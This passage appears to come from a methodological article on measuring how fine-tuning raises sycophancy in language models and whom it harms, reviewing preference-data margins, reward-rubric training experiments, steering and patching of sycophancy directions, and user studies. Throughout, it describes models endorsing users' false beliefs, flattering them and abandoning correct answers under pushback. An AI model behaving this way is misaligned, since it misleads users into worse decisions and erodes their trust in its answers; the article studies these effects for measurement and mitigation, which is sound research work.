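Preference data can help researchers decide where to look for the largest changes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded 41,783 examples from Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment and HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies.

| Margin in favour of the more validating reply (points) | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
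| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Contested claims about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Unverifiable claims about the user's own actions and work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

For valid factual claims, all three datasets reward agreement, as they should. In the last three rows, Community Alignment penalises agreement while the other two reward it. From low to high stakes, the margin rises from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but falls from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute such differences partly to the task, since a visitor voting for a favourite reply may judge differently from an annotator in a study of diverse values.

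These margins are associations. People may prefer the more validating reply because it is also clearer or more complete. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on the datasets, so a developer can use the table to form hypotheses about which groups to test, but not to estimate harm.

In a second experiment, they did train models, using an LLM judge to reward Llama 3.2 3B for expressing values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Each of the 20 values had two rubrics, one for rewarding the value and one for rewarding its opposite. The model wrote several replies to each prompt, and training made the replies that scored above average more likely.

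After 1,000 training steps, the models rewarded for a value agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of cases, compared with 36.93% for those rewarded for its opposite. The difference grew steadily during training, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.07 at step 250, 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000. At that point it was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. A model trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately in 37.89% of cases, so favouring the value raised the rate by about two points and favouring its opposite lowered it by about one.

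This comparison is cleaner than one between a model and its fine-tuned successor, because the two versions differ only in the rubric. But the researchers chose the values because they were likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. When they picked 20 values at random, some of the differences were negative. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can increase sycophancy, but not how often this happens. Like the study of training stages, it measures the change in sycophancy, not its effect on users.

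### A fine-tuning study that estimates an indirect effect

Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, come closest to the full analysis, though their mediator is a different behaviour, code-switching, in which a model mixes languages while it reasons. They fine-tuned three models in seven languages on six kinds of task, such as translating sentences into English. The outcome was whether the model then answered a reasoning question correctly.

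The mediator was a set of code-switching measures, including how often the model switched languages, which language dominated and whether it used accurate terms. Lin and Jurgens treated them as a joint mediator because some are undefined when a model never switches.

They fitted a regression to 80,532 answers to predict the chance of a right answer from the fine-tuning task and the code-switching. They then used its predictions to split the total effect into direct and indirect parts.

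The old and new models all answered the test questions, so the researchers could use the recorded values of M(0) and M(1) for each question instead of predicting them. They needed a statistical model only to estimate the mediator's effect on the outcome.

Training on translation had an estimated total effect close to zero (−0.08 points, 95% interval −1.08 to +0.85). The indirect effect through code-switching was +0.56 points (+0.34 to +0.80), and the direct effect was −0.63 (−1.61 to +0.21). A developer who looked only at the total effect would have missed the apparent benefit of the change in code-switching.

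The indirect effect also varied by language. It was +1.46 points in Yoruba and +1.30 in Amharic, but −0.61 in Hindi (interval −0.93 to −0.27). It varied even more between models, from +2.22 points for a version of Llama trained by DeepSeek to −0.18 for Phi-4. In this conditional mediation analysis of a fine-tuned model, the mediator therefore appears to harm a group. But Lin and Jurgens compared languages and models they had chosen in advance and didn't search for other groups.

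The results depend on strong assumptions:

- **No hidden cause of both code-switching and right answers.** The regression allows some questions and languages to be harder than others, which removes part of the confounding by difficulty. But a model that understands a particular question may both use accurate terms and answer correctly. Training on translation could also improve understanding, which would make it a post-treatment confounder.
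- **No interaction between the training and the mediator.** The regression as described gives code-switching the same effect on the odds of a right answer after every kind of training. If translation training made a switch into English more useful, the split between direct and indirect effects would be wrong.
- **The same effect of code-switching in every group.** The study describes a single regression for all languages and models. If the estimates for each language use it, the −0.61 for Hindi means that Hindi reasoning changed in ways that predict wrong answers across the whole dataset. It doesn't show that those changes do harm in Hindi.

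The intervals allow for the choice of test questions but not for failures of these assumptions. A sensitivity analysis like the one by Imai and colleagues would show how much hidden confounding would reduce the +0.56 to zero.

### From paired data to a conditional mediation analysis

A developer could extend a study like the warmth experiment in these steps:

1. **Train a control.** Fine-tune a second copy of the old model on the same conversations with the original replies. Comparing it with the warm model shows the effect of warmth, while comparing the old model with the warm one shows the effect of the whole update.
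2. **Split the questions.** Use one half to look for groups and the other to estimate effects. Keep every version of a question in the same half, so that the plain version can't help to find a group that the sad version then confirms.
3. **Sample each prompt repeatedly.** Count refusals instead of dropping them.
4. **Separate the mediator from the outcome.** Record whether the first reply endorses the user's belief, then measure what happens afterwards.
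5. **Test what each model knows.** Ask every question without the false belief as well, and compare the models on questions that both get right.
6. **Estimate the missing term for each prompt.** Apply the mediation formula to each prompt separately, which requires the new model to give both kinds of reply. For the programmer's bug, the result is 62%, so the direct effect is +8 points and the indirect effect −12.
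7. **Average within groups.** Report the total, direct and indirect effects for each group in the second half of the questions, with a correction for the number of groups. Add a sensitivity analysis for the indirect effects.

Step 6 compares replies to the same prompt, so it removes confounding by difficulty. It still assumes that sycophantic replies don't differ from the others in other ways that affect the outcome, such as misreading the program. Sampling more replies can't test this assumption, but the developer can rely on it less by setting the level of sycophancy directly.

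## Experiments that set the level of sycophancy directly

If an experimenter uses a coin toss to decide which replies to the programmer's bug will be sycophantic, misreading the program can't explain why those replies contain worse code, because the toss doesn't depend on how the model read the program. Randomising the reply therefore replaces the second half of the sequential ignorability assumption within one model. Linking the two models still requires a further assumption or a different design.

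### The parallel design

Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, split a sample at random into two experiments. The first randomises only the model. The second randomises both the model and the kind of reply. For group B, the users who state a false belief, the worked example would give these results:

| Right answers in group B | Old model | New model | Difference (points) |
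|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, replies left alone | 54% | 50% | −4 |
| Second experiment, non-sycophantic reply assigned | 60% | 68% | +8 |
| Second experiment, sycophantic reply assigned | 30% | 38% | +8 |

The first experiment identifies the total effect and the rise in sycophancy. The second identifies the average effect of a sycophantic reply under each model, and the effect of changing the model while the reply stays fixed. Neither measures Y(1, M(0)), the outcome under the new model with sycophancy held at the old model's level.

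We can separate the direct and indirect effects by assuming "no interaction", which means that, for every user, a sycophantic reply changes the outcome by the same amount under both models. The +8 is then the direct effect, and the indirect effect is the rest of the total: −4 − 8 = −12 points.

In the version with easy and hard prompts, where sycophancy did no harm, the second experiment would give 54% for the old model and 50% for the new one after either kind of reply. It would therefore find a direct effect of −4 points and an indirect effect of 0, which are both correct, even though nobody recorded how hard the prompts were. The mediation formula gave −12 points from the same users.

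The second experiment can partly test for interaction. If the new model's sycophantic replies were more persuasive, so that only 28% of the group ended up right after one, the two differences would be +8 and −2 instead of equal. A developer who ignored this and assigned each kind of reply half the time would average them to +3 and report an indirect effect of −13 points, when the true figure is −16. But equal averages don't prove the no-interaction assumption. Imai and colleagues construct a population in which the averages are equal and the design's estimate of the indirect effect is zero, yet the true effect is 1 for everybody. They suggest running the design separately within groups whose features predict the size of the interaction, which a developer looking for harmed groups would want to do anyway.

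Alternatively, the developer can put the second experiment's success rates into the mediation formula. This gives the correct −16 points in the variant, but it requires cross-world independence, which no experiment can test. With neither assumption, the developer can only bound the indirect effect. In the original example, the first experiment alone puts group B's indirect effect between −50 and +43 points, and adding the second narrows the range to between −38 and +2. For a yes-or-no mediator and outcome, Imai and colleagues prove that the range from the first experiment alone always includes zero, while the two experiments together can sometimes show whether the effect is positive or negative.

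### The crossover design

For prompts, a developer can avoid both assumptions by using what Imai and colleagues call a crossover design. Each unit goes through both conditions, and the second time the experimenter sets the mediator to the value it took the first time. In their example, a researcher collects real résumés from Black applicants and replaces the names with typically white ones, changing only the apparent race and keeping the qualifications the same.

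In the same way, a developer makes the new model accept or reject the user's claim, whichever the old model did in reply to the same prompt. The outcome is then Y(1, M(0)). People might remember the first conversation during the second, but a model can start each conversation with no memory of the other.

For the programmer's bug, the developer would make the new model accept the diagnosis in 20 of 100 runs, as the old model did, then count how often the code works. The code will work in about 62% of runs if accepting the diagnosis caused the whole gap between the two kinds of reply, and in about 50% if misreading the program did. The result is only as reliable as the method of making the model accept or reject the diagnosis.

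### Instructions and rewrites

The simplest tool is a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. The same instruction may work better in one group than in another, so the developer has to calibrate its use for each group. Suppose an instruction to correct mistakes cuts the new model's sycophancy from 60% to 10% in group B and from 12% to 4% in group A, which is everyone else. Adding it to a random 80% of group B's conversations and 25% of group A's would return both groups to their old levels, 20% and 10%. This matches the overall rate in each group but not the rate on each prompt, so it estimates an interventional effect.

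An instruction encourages a kind of reply but doesn't guarantee it. Imai and colleagues adapt both designs to encouragement, but the adapted versions give the indirect effect only for the cases that the encouragement can change. They also require that the encouragement never backfires and that it affects the outcome only through the mediator.

The developer can set the level of sycophancy in the replies themselves by having a language model rewrite some of the new model's sycophantic replies to correct the user, leaving the rest of the content unchanged. If fine-tuning never made a reply less sycophantic, restoring the old level of sycophancy means rewriting two-thirds of the sycophantic replies in group B and a sixth of those in group A. This method works for outcomes measured in the user. It doesn't work if the outcome is whether the code in the reply runs, because a rewrite that leaves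 the code unchanged can't affect that outcome, and one that edits the code affects it directly.

Rewrites also make changes that nobody requested. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) used rewriting to test how qualities such as positive sentiment affect the scores given by reward models, which score replies during training. When GPT-4o rewrote a reply to change one of these qualities, it nearly always corrected typos as well. The paper's method therefore rewrites the rewrite and compares the two, instead of comparing the first rewrite with the original.

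Suppose sycophancy lowers the share of right answers by 30 points, and any rewrite raises it by 3 points by tidying the prose. Comparing sycophantic replies with rewrites that remove the sycophancy makes the drop look like 33 points. Comparing the other replies with rewrites that add sycophancy makes it look like 27. If a second rewrite restores the original level of sycophancy and replaces the original reply in the comparison, both sides have the tidier prose, and the difference is 30 points.

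The proof that this works assumes that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they affect the score in the same way whatever the quality being tested. The first assumption is doubtful for sycophancy because correcting someone, unlike agreeing, usually requires a reason, so rewrites towards correction will tend to add information.

Reber and colleagues also point out that removing a quality from replies that have it can have a different effect from adding it to replies that lack it. To estimate the indirect effect, the developer needs to know how sycophancy changes the outcome for the replies that fine-tuning made sycophantic.

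### Steering and patching

Steering adds a direction to a model's internal activations as it generates text. The developer would steer the fine-tuned model away from sycophancy, choosing for each group the strength that returns its sycophancy rate to the level before fine-tuning.

The directions can be fairly specific to one behaviour. In Qwen3-30B, Vennemeyer and colleagues changed agreement with false claims by 16.6 points on average across layers. Of the two other behaviours, praise and agreement with true claims, the more affected one changed by 1.0 point. On harder questions about common misconceptions, the ratio between the two changes was only 4.5 to 1. If that ratio held, cutting sycophancy by 40 points could change another behaviour by about 9 points. A developer who steered every conversation might then make the model less willing to agree with users who are right.

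In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) compared steering with simpler interventions. They asked Gemma-3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B factual questions, then challenged each answer with polite doubt. To find directions for steering, they trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from the activations whether the model will abandon a correct answer. They steered along these directions in attention heads, which move information between words, and in MLP layers, which process each word separately.

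| Right answers (%) | Gemma-3, before challenge | Gemma-3, after | Llama 3.2, before challenge | Llama 3.2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 52.4 | 42.6 | 51.8 | 37.2 |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 62.8 | 48.1 | 58.5 | 48.2 |
| Random direction, attention heads | 50.0 | 42.7 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Random direction, MLP layers | 54.2 | 45.1 | 51.8 | 42.0 |
| Probe direction, attention heads | 54.8 | 53.6 | 51.2 | 49.3 |
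| Probe direction, MLP layers | 50.0 | 39.6 | 53.8 | 39.8 |

Steering the attention heads worked best, raising accuracy after the challenge by 11 to 12 points while barely changing accuracy before it. The MLP probes detected sycophancy in Gemma-3 with up to 97.3% accuracy but were no use for steering, so a developer can't assume that a direction that predicts sycophancy will also control it.

Activation patching copies activations from one model or run into another. Ciaperoni and colleagues copied them from an old model into its fine-tuned successor. This comes closest to building Y(1, M(0)) inside a model, although the behaviour they studied was bad medical advice, not sycophancy. Fine-tuning had made a small Qwen model less likely to recommend urgent care. Copying the old model's activations into the third-to-last layer of the fine-tuned model raised the rate of these recommendations by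 11.8 points (95% interval 2.2 to 20.4). Copying in the opposite direction lowered the old model's rate by 18.3 points.

But nearly everything the model has computed passes through that layer, so the patch also replaces the new model's factual information and writing style. To isolate sycophancy, a developer could copy only the part of the activations along a sycophancy direction, then compare each group's outcomes with and without this patch. This assumes that the direction represents sycophancy in both models.

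### When the intervention changes something else

The main objection to all these tools is that they may affect the outcome in ways other than through sycophancy. Suppose an instruction returns group B's sycophancy to 20% but also makes the model more careful, which raises the share of right answers by 5 points. The developer would measure Y(1, M(0)) as 67% instead of 62%, and report an indirect effect of −17 points instead of −12.

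The instruction that Genadi and colleagues tested had a side effect of this kind. It raised Gemma-3's accuracy by 10.4 points before any challenge, when the model had nothing to give in to, and by only 5.5 points after a challenge. The second gain is therefore not evidence that the model had become less deferential.

Steering the attention heads also did more than intended in Gemma-3. The share of right answers that the model abandoned fell only from 40.7% to 34.4%, which accounts for about 5 points of the 11-point gain in accuracy after the challenge. The other 6 points came from the model correcting answers that were wrong at first. In Llama 3.2, the share fell from 51.7% to 25.0%, and the whole gain came from keeping right answers.

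Reversing part of the fine-tuning is even less specific. In *TuCo*, Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025) split each layer's output into what the pre-trained model would have produced and a remainder due to fine-tuning, then made the remainder larger or smaller. This changed scores on some academic subjects by up to 5%. Enlarging the remainder by 25% in one Llama 2 model raised its agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%.

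Stronger interventions do more damage to the model's other abilities. When Genadi and colleagues steered four MLP layers of Llama 3.2 instead of one, accuracy before the challenge fell from 51.8% to 41.5%, and multi-layer steering often produced incoherent text. This is a particular problem when searching for harmed groups, because the group where fine-tuning added the most sycophancy needs the largest cut. Returning sycophancy to its old level takes a cut of 40 points in group B and 2 points in group A, so the estimate is likely to be less reliable in group B.

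One way a developer can check for side effects is with a placebo, such as a random direction of the same size. In Llama 3.2, a random push to the MLP layers raised accuracy after the challenge by 4.8 points, more than the probe's 2.6, so the probe's gain there is little evidence that its direction helped. In the attention heads, random directions added 0.1 points in Gemma-3 and 1.8 in Llama 3.2, far less than the probe's 11.0 and 12.1. Ciaperoni and colleagues used two other placebos, applying their patch in an early layer and to a model fine-tuned on good medical advice, and found no significant effect in either case.

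The developer can also measure outcomes that the intervention should leave unchanged, such as the share of right answers to group B's questions with the false belief removed. If the intervention raises right answers by 5 points there too, subtracting those points from the 67% gives the correct 62%, provided the side effect is equally large with and without the belief. The developer should also track reply length and agreement with true claims in each group, because a side effect confined to one group would look like a difference in the harm from sycophancy.

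Finally, the developer can compare estimates from an instruction, a rewrite and a steering direction. These tools are unlikely to have the same side effects, so similar estimates from all three would be fairly convincing. This only works if the tools are independent, and a probe and a rewriter that rely on the same faulty labels will share their errors. Using several attention heads together isn't independent confirmation either. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *CauSM*, object that the usual methods for finding sycophancy-related heads treat the heads' outputs as independent.

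### A mediation analysis of steering

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) combined steering with formal mediation analysis. They gave Gemma 3 27B 500 multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. They computed a confidence direction by subtracting the model's average activations on 25 low-confidence questions from its average activations on 25 high-confidence ones. Abstention fell from 66.5% when they steered towards the lowest confidence to 7.0% when they steered towards the highest.

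They then asked whether steering worked by changing the model's confidence or its policy for acting on that confidence. With X as the steering strength, they fitted

M₁ = a₁X + error

M₂ = a₂X + error

log-odds of abstaining = c′X + b₁M₁ + b₂M₂

M₁ is the change in confidence in the best answer minus the change in confidence in abstaining. M₂ is the change in how likely the model is to abstain at a given level of confidence. The total effect was −0.82. The path through confidence (M₁), a₁b₁, accounted for −0.55 of this, or 67.1%, and the path through policy (M₂), a₂b₂, accounted for −0.22, or 26.2%.

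The direct effect, c′, was −0.32, or 39% of the total effect, so the percentages for the three paths add up to about 132%. Kumaran and colleagues explain that effects on the log-odds scale don't sum exactly. Dividing each path by the sum of all three instead gives about 50% for confidence, 20% for policy and 29% for the direct effect. Working with probabilities, as the mediation formula does, would avoid the problem.

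The equations also assume linear effects, no interaction between steering and the mediators, and no hidden cause that affects both a mediator and abstention. The researchers set the steering strength but only observed the mediators, so the analysis is a single experiment in the sense of Imai and colleagues. That design doesn't rule out such a hidden cause. Comparing each question with its own unsteered baseline removes fixed differences between questions, and adjusting for difficulty changed the 67.1% only slightly, to 71.0%.

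A more serious problem is that the mediators overlap with the outcome. The model chose whichever option had the highest probability, so it abstained when its confidence in abstaining exceeded its confidence in the best answer. M₁ is the change in the difference between these two confidences, and M₂ comes from curves fitted to the abstentions. Much of the mediated effect therefore follows from how the mediators were constructed, as it would if a developer defined sycophancy as giving a wrong answer. The finding that abstention fell sharply doesn't depend on the mediation analysis. A better test of the path through confidence would measure the steered model's confidence on the same questions without the option to abstain.

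A developer could adapt the design to fine-tuning by running two experiments. The first would vary the model instead of the steering strength, and the second would use steering to set the level of sycophancy. Repeating both experiments for each group would give that group's indirect effect through sycophancy.

### Components inside a model and behaviour that users see

Interpretability researchers also use "mediation" for effects that run through a part of the model. Chen and colleagues study how a user's stated opinion changes a model's answer. The opinion is the treatment, an attention head is the mediator, and the model's own answer is the outcome. They copy a head's output from a run without the opinion into a run with it, and calculate how much of the change in the answer this undoes:

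share undone = (D_patched − D_opinion) / (D_plain − D_opinion)

D is the model's preference for its original answer over the one the user suggested. A share of 0 means the head carries none of the opinion's effect, and 1 means it carries all of it.

Some attention heads matter whenever a model looks up an answer, even if the user gives no opinion. To identify these heads, Chen and colleagues swapped the letters of two answer options without adding an opinion, which also changes the letter the model should choose. In Llama-3.1-8B, late heads mattered both when the letters were swapped and when an opinion was added, while a few earlier heads mattered only when there was an opinion. Disabling a small set of the early heads removed most of the sycophancy and hardly affected accuracy on plain questions. In the other two models, the sycophancy depended on more heads.

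A developer could copy the outputs of these heads from the old model into the new one to find out whether fine-tuning raised sycophancy through them. This would help explain the change in the mediator, and perhaps suggest how to reverse it, but it would not measure how sycophantic replies affect users. Even if the heads accounted for the entire rise in group B's sycophancy, from 20% to 60%, the rise would not harm the group if its members checked every answer.

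## Randomised experiments with human users

Experiments with participants can measure what people believe, decide or learn after a conversation. Tests on models can't show whether people check an answer, believe it or act on it. In these experiments, researchers can also define groups by traits recorded before the conversation, such as experience or trust in AI.

Fine-tuning has an indirect effect through sycophancy only if it changes sycophancy and sycophancy changes the outcome. PRISM-X, a large experiment, tests the first condition by comparing models with and without fine-tuning. The other experiments below test only the second, because researchers set the level of sycophancy themselves.

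### Fine-tuning and user preferences in PRISM-X

In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot replies for a dataset called PRISM. Two years later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of them for *PRISM-X*. The researchers had fine-tuned two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the ratings. One learned from everyone's pooled ratings, and the other also learned a profile of each user. Each participant talked to both versions, the original model, and an untuned model whose prompt described the user, without knowing which was which. They did this four times, once each on any subject, their values, a controversial issue and their emotional wellbeing.

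On a 100-point scale, participants rated the pooled version 4.3 points above the original model, the personalised version 5.8 points above it, and the prompted model 3.6 points below it. An LLM judge scored four traits of the replies from 1 to 10, and a regression estimated how each trait related to the ratings. The last column gives the product of the two estimates.

| Trait | Change with fine-tuning | Rating points per point of the trait | Product |
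|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.88 | +2.2 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.25 | +1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.11 | +0.7 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | Not significant | – |

Participants rated the two fine-tuned models about 6.9 points above the two untuned ones on average, so sycophancy would account for about a sixth of the gain. But only the first column of numbers comes from the experimental comparison. The second column shows an association, so multiplying the two gives an indirect effect only if nothing unmeasured affects both a reply's sycophancy and its rating.

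That is doubtful, because users help shape the replies. Kirk and colleagues found that when a user's message was more sycophantic, the model's next reply tended to be too, and the reverse. A conversation that happens to go well could therefore produce both more flattery and a higher rating. Fine-tuning also made replies longer, which people preferred. The regression adjusts for length, but length may be a post-treatment confounder.

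Even a perfect estimate would only measure approval, which can rise while the number of correct answers falls. Kirk and colleagues say their experiment doesn't address the longer-term effects of sycophancy on users.

The researchers also tested whether the advantage of fine-tuning differed between the four subjects of conversation, and found no significant difference on any measure of preference. Comparing these groups is valid because the researchers assigned the subjects before either model replied. But the test covers only the total effect on preference. The rise of 0.50 in sycophancy is an average over all four subjects, so it could be larger in one of them.

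Kirk and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could replace human users by giving it each participant's profile. The simulated users ranked the four models in the right order overall. But when GPT-4o read a participant's actual conversations, it picked that person's favourite model only 40.1% of the time, while participants' own ratings matched their first choice 68.8% of the time. The simulated users were also much more alike than real ones, so they are particularly unsuitable for finding groups that differ from the average.

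### Sycophancy, beliefs and decisions

The measured effect of sycophancy depends heavily on what researchers compare it with. In an earlier version of their study of personal conflicts, Cheng and colleagues describe two preregistered experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot.

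| Effect of sycophantic replies (seven-point scales) | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |

These figures compare agreement with criticism. In the live experiment, the researchers told the non-sycophantic chatbot to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. A fine-tuning change is unlikely to turn a model that condemns its users into one that endorses them, so its effect would probably be smaller. The live experiment also used ambiguous conflicts, and some participants may have had good reason not to apologise.

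A neutral chatbot is a better comparison for developers who want to isolate the effect of affirmation. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot reported being less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they didn't spend significantly less time with others.

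Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that 41% of this drop arose because the sycophantic chatbot made people feel almost as well understood by AI as by other people. In this analysis, sycophancy is the treatment and feeling understood is part of the mediator. The researchers randomised the chatbot but not the mediator, so the estimate still depends on sequential ignorability. In a similar analysis of why people became more inclined to ask the chatbot for advice, they attribute 59% of the shift to feeling understood, 48% to finding the conversations helpful and 34% to feeling good afterwards. These shares add up to 141%, so they can't be separate paths.

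*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) also included decisions made without AI. Its 1,510 participants each completed ten of 30 tasks, such as investing money or estimating a tax bill. They said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first talked to an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. Even the ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning.

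Yet the ordinary chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. The more sycophantic chatbot did so by only 0.03, which was not significantly different from zero. The added sycophancy had cancelled most of the effect of the advice, so a researcher who compared only the more sycophantic chatbot with no chatbot would have concluded that AI advice did almost nothing.

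The ordinary chatbot moved people's choices towards the middle, which isn't always an improvement, but on tasks with a correct answer it also reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic chatbot made people more certain of their choices and reduced errors by less, although the difference in error reduction was not always significant. Of 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% wrongly expected the ordinary chatbot to push people's choices further apart.

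Sycophancy did clearer damage when users started with false beliefs, as they do in group B of the worked example. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, asked 24 machine-learning novices to debug two models, each with four planted errors. Each participant used a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions and another that corrected them. With the sycophantic chatbot:

- participants corrected fewer of their misconceptions between a quiz before the task and one after it;
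- 47.4% of interactions showed unhelpful over-reliance, against 3% with the other chatbot;
- participants' models performed significantly worse.

Even so, they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they noticed no difference. The size of the harm may differ elsewhere, though, because Bo and colleagues used another language model, which had the solutions, to identify each user's misconceptions and pass them to both chatbots. An ordinary model that tried to correct users would miss some of these errors, so replacing it with a sycophantic one would do less harm.

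*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and made people more certain. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, however, standard models did not affect attitudes in these experiments, while models explicitly made sycophantic, or the opposite, sometimes did.

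In other tasks, even extreme sycophancy had little measurable effect. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used instructions to create four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. On a test of factual questions with repeated pushback, the version told to be objective was right 81.9% of the time and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. Yet when 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four, how often they changed their opinions did not differ significantly between versions. Nor did the quality of the final drafts when 198 other people used one of the versions for feedback on emails. With about 50 people per version, the experiments could have missed moderate effects. Another possible explanation is that some tasks, such as writing to a landlord about noise, may give a sycophantic model few false claims to endorse.

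### Tests of who is affected most

Several of these studies compared effects between groups.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Model | Four subjects of conversation, set by the design | No significant difference in preference |
| Cheng and colleagues | Sycophancy | Demographics, personality, attitudes to AI and other traits | No significant difference |
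| Ibrahim and colleagues, three-week study | Sycophancy | Social network, agreeableness and prior trust in AI advice, all preregistered | No significant difference in the main outcomes |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Chat or no chat, sycophancy, and model | Preregistered types of task; frequency of AI use | No significant difference by task; the ordinary chatbot moderated the choices of weekly AI users more |
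| Bo and colleagues | Sycophancy | Novices only | No comparison |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that anyone can be susceptible, not just vulnerable people, but their data support a weaker claim because the live experiment could easily have missed a large difference between groups. If the effect on willingness to repair a real conflict were three times as large in one half of the participants as in the other, the experiment's margin of error implies that a single test would miss the difference more often than not. Correcting for tests of many traits would make it even harder to detect.

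Another problem is that Cheng and colleagues asked about attitudes to AI after participants had read the chatbot's responses or talked to it, which could have changed those attitudes. Unlike age, attitudes aren't safe to record afterwards. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, Rathje and colleagues instead recorded people's political attitudes and certainty before assigning them to a chatbot. Either could therefore define groups.

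Comparing outcomes within a group can mislead if the treatment affects who belongs to it, even when the group was chosen in advance. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) studied 557 people trying to discover a hidden rule, with feedback that tended either to confirm or to challenge their guesses. One hypothesis was that, among people who failed to find the rule, confirming feedback would raise confidence more than challenging feedback. But the feedback can affect who fails, so part of any difference in confidence could come from differences between the people who failed under each type of feedback.

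Conlon and Schwardmann compared the ordinary chatbot with no chatbot, so their results show whether the effect of AI advice varies between tasks and people. A developer wants to know whether the harm from added sycophancy varies, and it could vary even if the benefit of advice didn't.

### Joining two experiments into one path

A developer could try to combine one experiment on each link. For users with features x, let Δ(x) be the rise in the share of sycophantic replies after fine-tuning, from the first experiment. Let β(x) be the effect of a sycophantic reply on the outcome, from the second. The estimated indirect effect is

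δ(x) = Δ(x) × β(x)

This is only correct if β(x) carries over, meaning a sycophantic reply from the new model would have the same effect on users in the first experiment as was measured in the second. Random assignment within each experiment doesn't guarantee this, because people weren't randomly assigned to one experiment or the other.

Suppose sycophancy rises by 40 points when group B's messages are replayed, and a separate experiment with novices finds that a sycophantic reply lowers right answers by 30 points. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of −12 points. But if half of group B are experts, who lose only 5 points, the average loss is 17.5 points and the indirect effect is −7. If both experiments recorded expertise and the second included some experts, the developer can correct for this by multiplying the two effects separately for novices and experts, then averaging the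 results, weighted by each type's share of group B.

The effect depends on the model as much as on the users. Even if group B were all novices, an estimate of −12 points would be wrong for the earlier variant with more persuasive sycophantic replies, where the indirect effect is −16. Replies with the same label can also differ in what they leave out. Cheng and colleagues found that their sycophantic chatbots mentioned the other person's perspective less often. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of supporting arguments predicted a chatbot's effect on choices better than its agreement or flattery did. A new model that flatters users but still gives the opposing arguments may therefore do less harm than either study suggests.

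Finally, the two experiments must measure the same kind of sycophancy and a relevant outcome. In PRISM-X, sycophancy rose by 0.50 on a scale with a range of nine points, or one-eighteenth of the range. Multiplying this by the 0.49-point loss in willingness to repair a real conflict would give an indirect effect of about −0.03 points. That figure has no useful meaning, because the calculation treats the two chatbots in the conflict experiment as the ends of the PRISM-X scale and assumes that the effect is proportional to the score. It also applies results for people discussing a conflict with GPT-4o to people discussing other subjects with a much smaller model.

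The first link may not carry over between models either, because the same stage of training raised sycophancy in some of Yang and colleagues' comparisons but not in others. Developers can measure this link on their own models, but measuring the second requires new participants, so they are more likely to rely on existing studies for it.

It is safer to estimate both links with the same models and the same kind of users. Conlon and Schwardmann's design shows that this is practical. They randomised both the model (GPT-4o or GPT-5.2) and its level of sycophancy (two levels), and collected about 2,500 conversations for each of the four combinations. A developer could do the same with the old and fine-tuned models to check whether added sycophancy has the same effect with both. The instructions only shift sycophancy, so the developer would also need to measure how far they shift it in each group.

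Even then, multiplying the increase in sycophantic replies within a group by their average effect on that group assumes that the users whose replies become sycophantic are as easily misled as the rest of the group. Participants may also behave differently from the developer's customers. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants talked to the chatbot for at most four minutes about tasks the researchers had chosen, while a customer may return to the same problem for weeks and check the advice against what happens.

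## Deployed systems: A/B tests and usage records

A company that runs a chat service can observe how customers use a model for their own problems over weeks or months. It can also run an A/B test to estimate the total effect of an update on any outcome it records. In the best-documented case of a sycophantic update, the sycophantic version did better on the recorded outcomes.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

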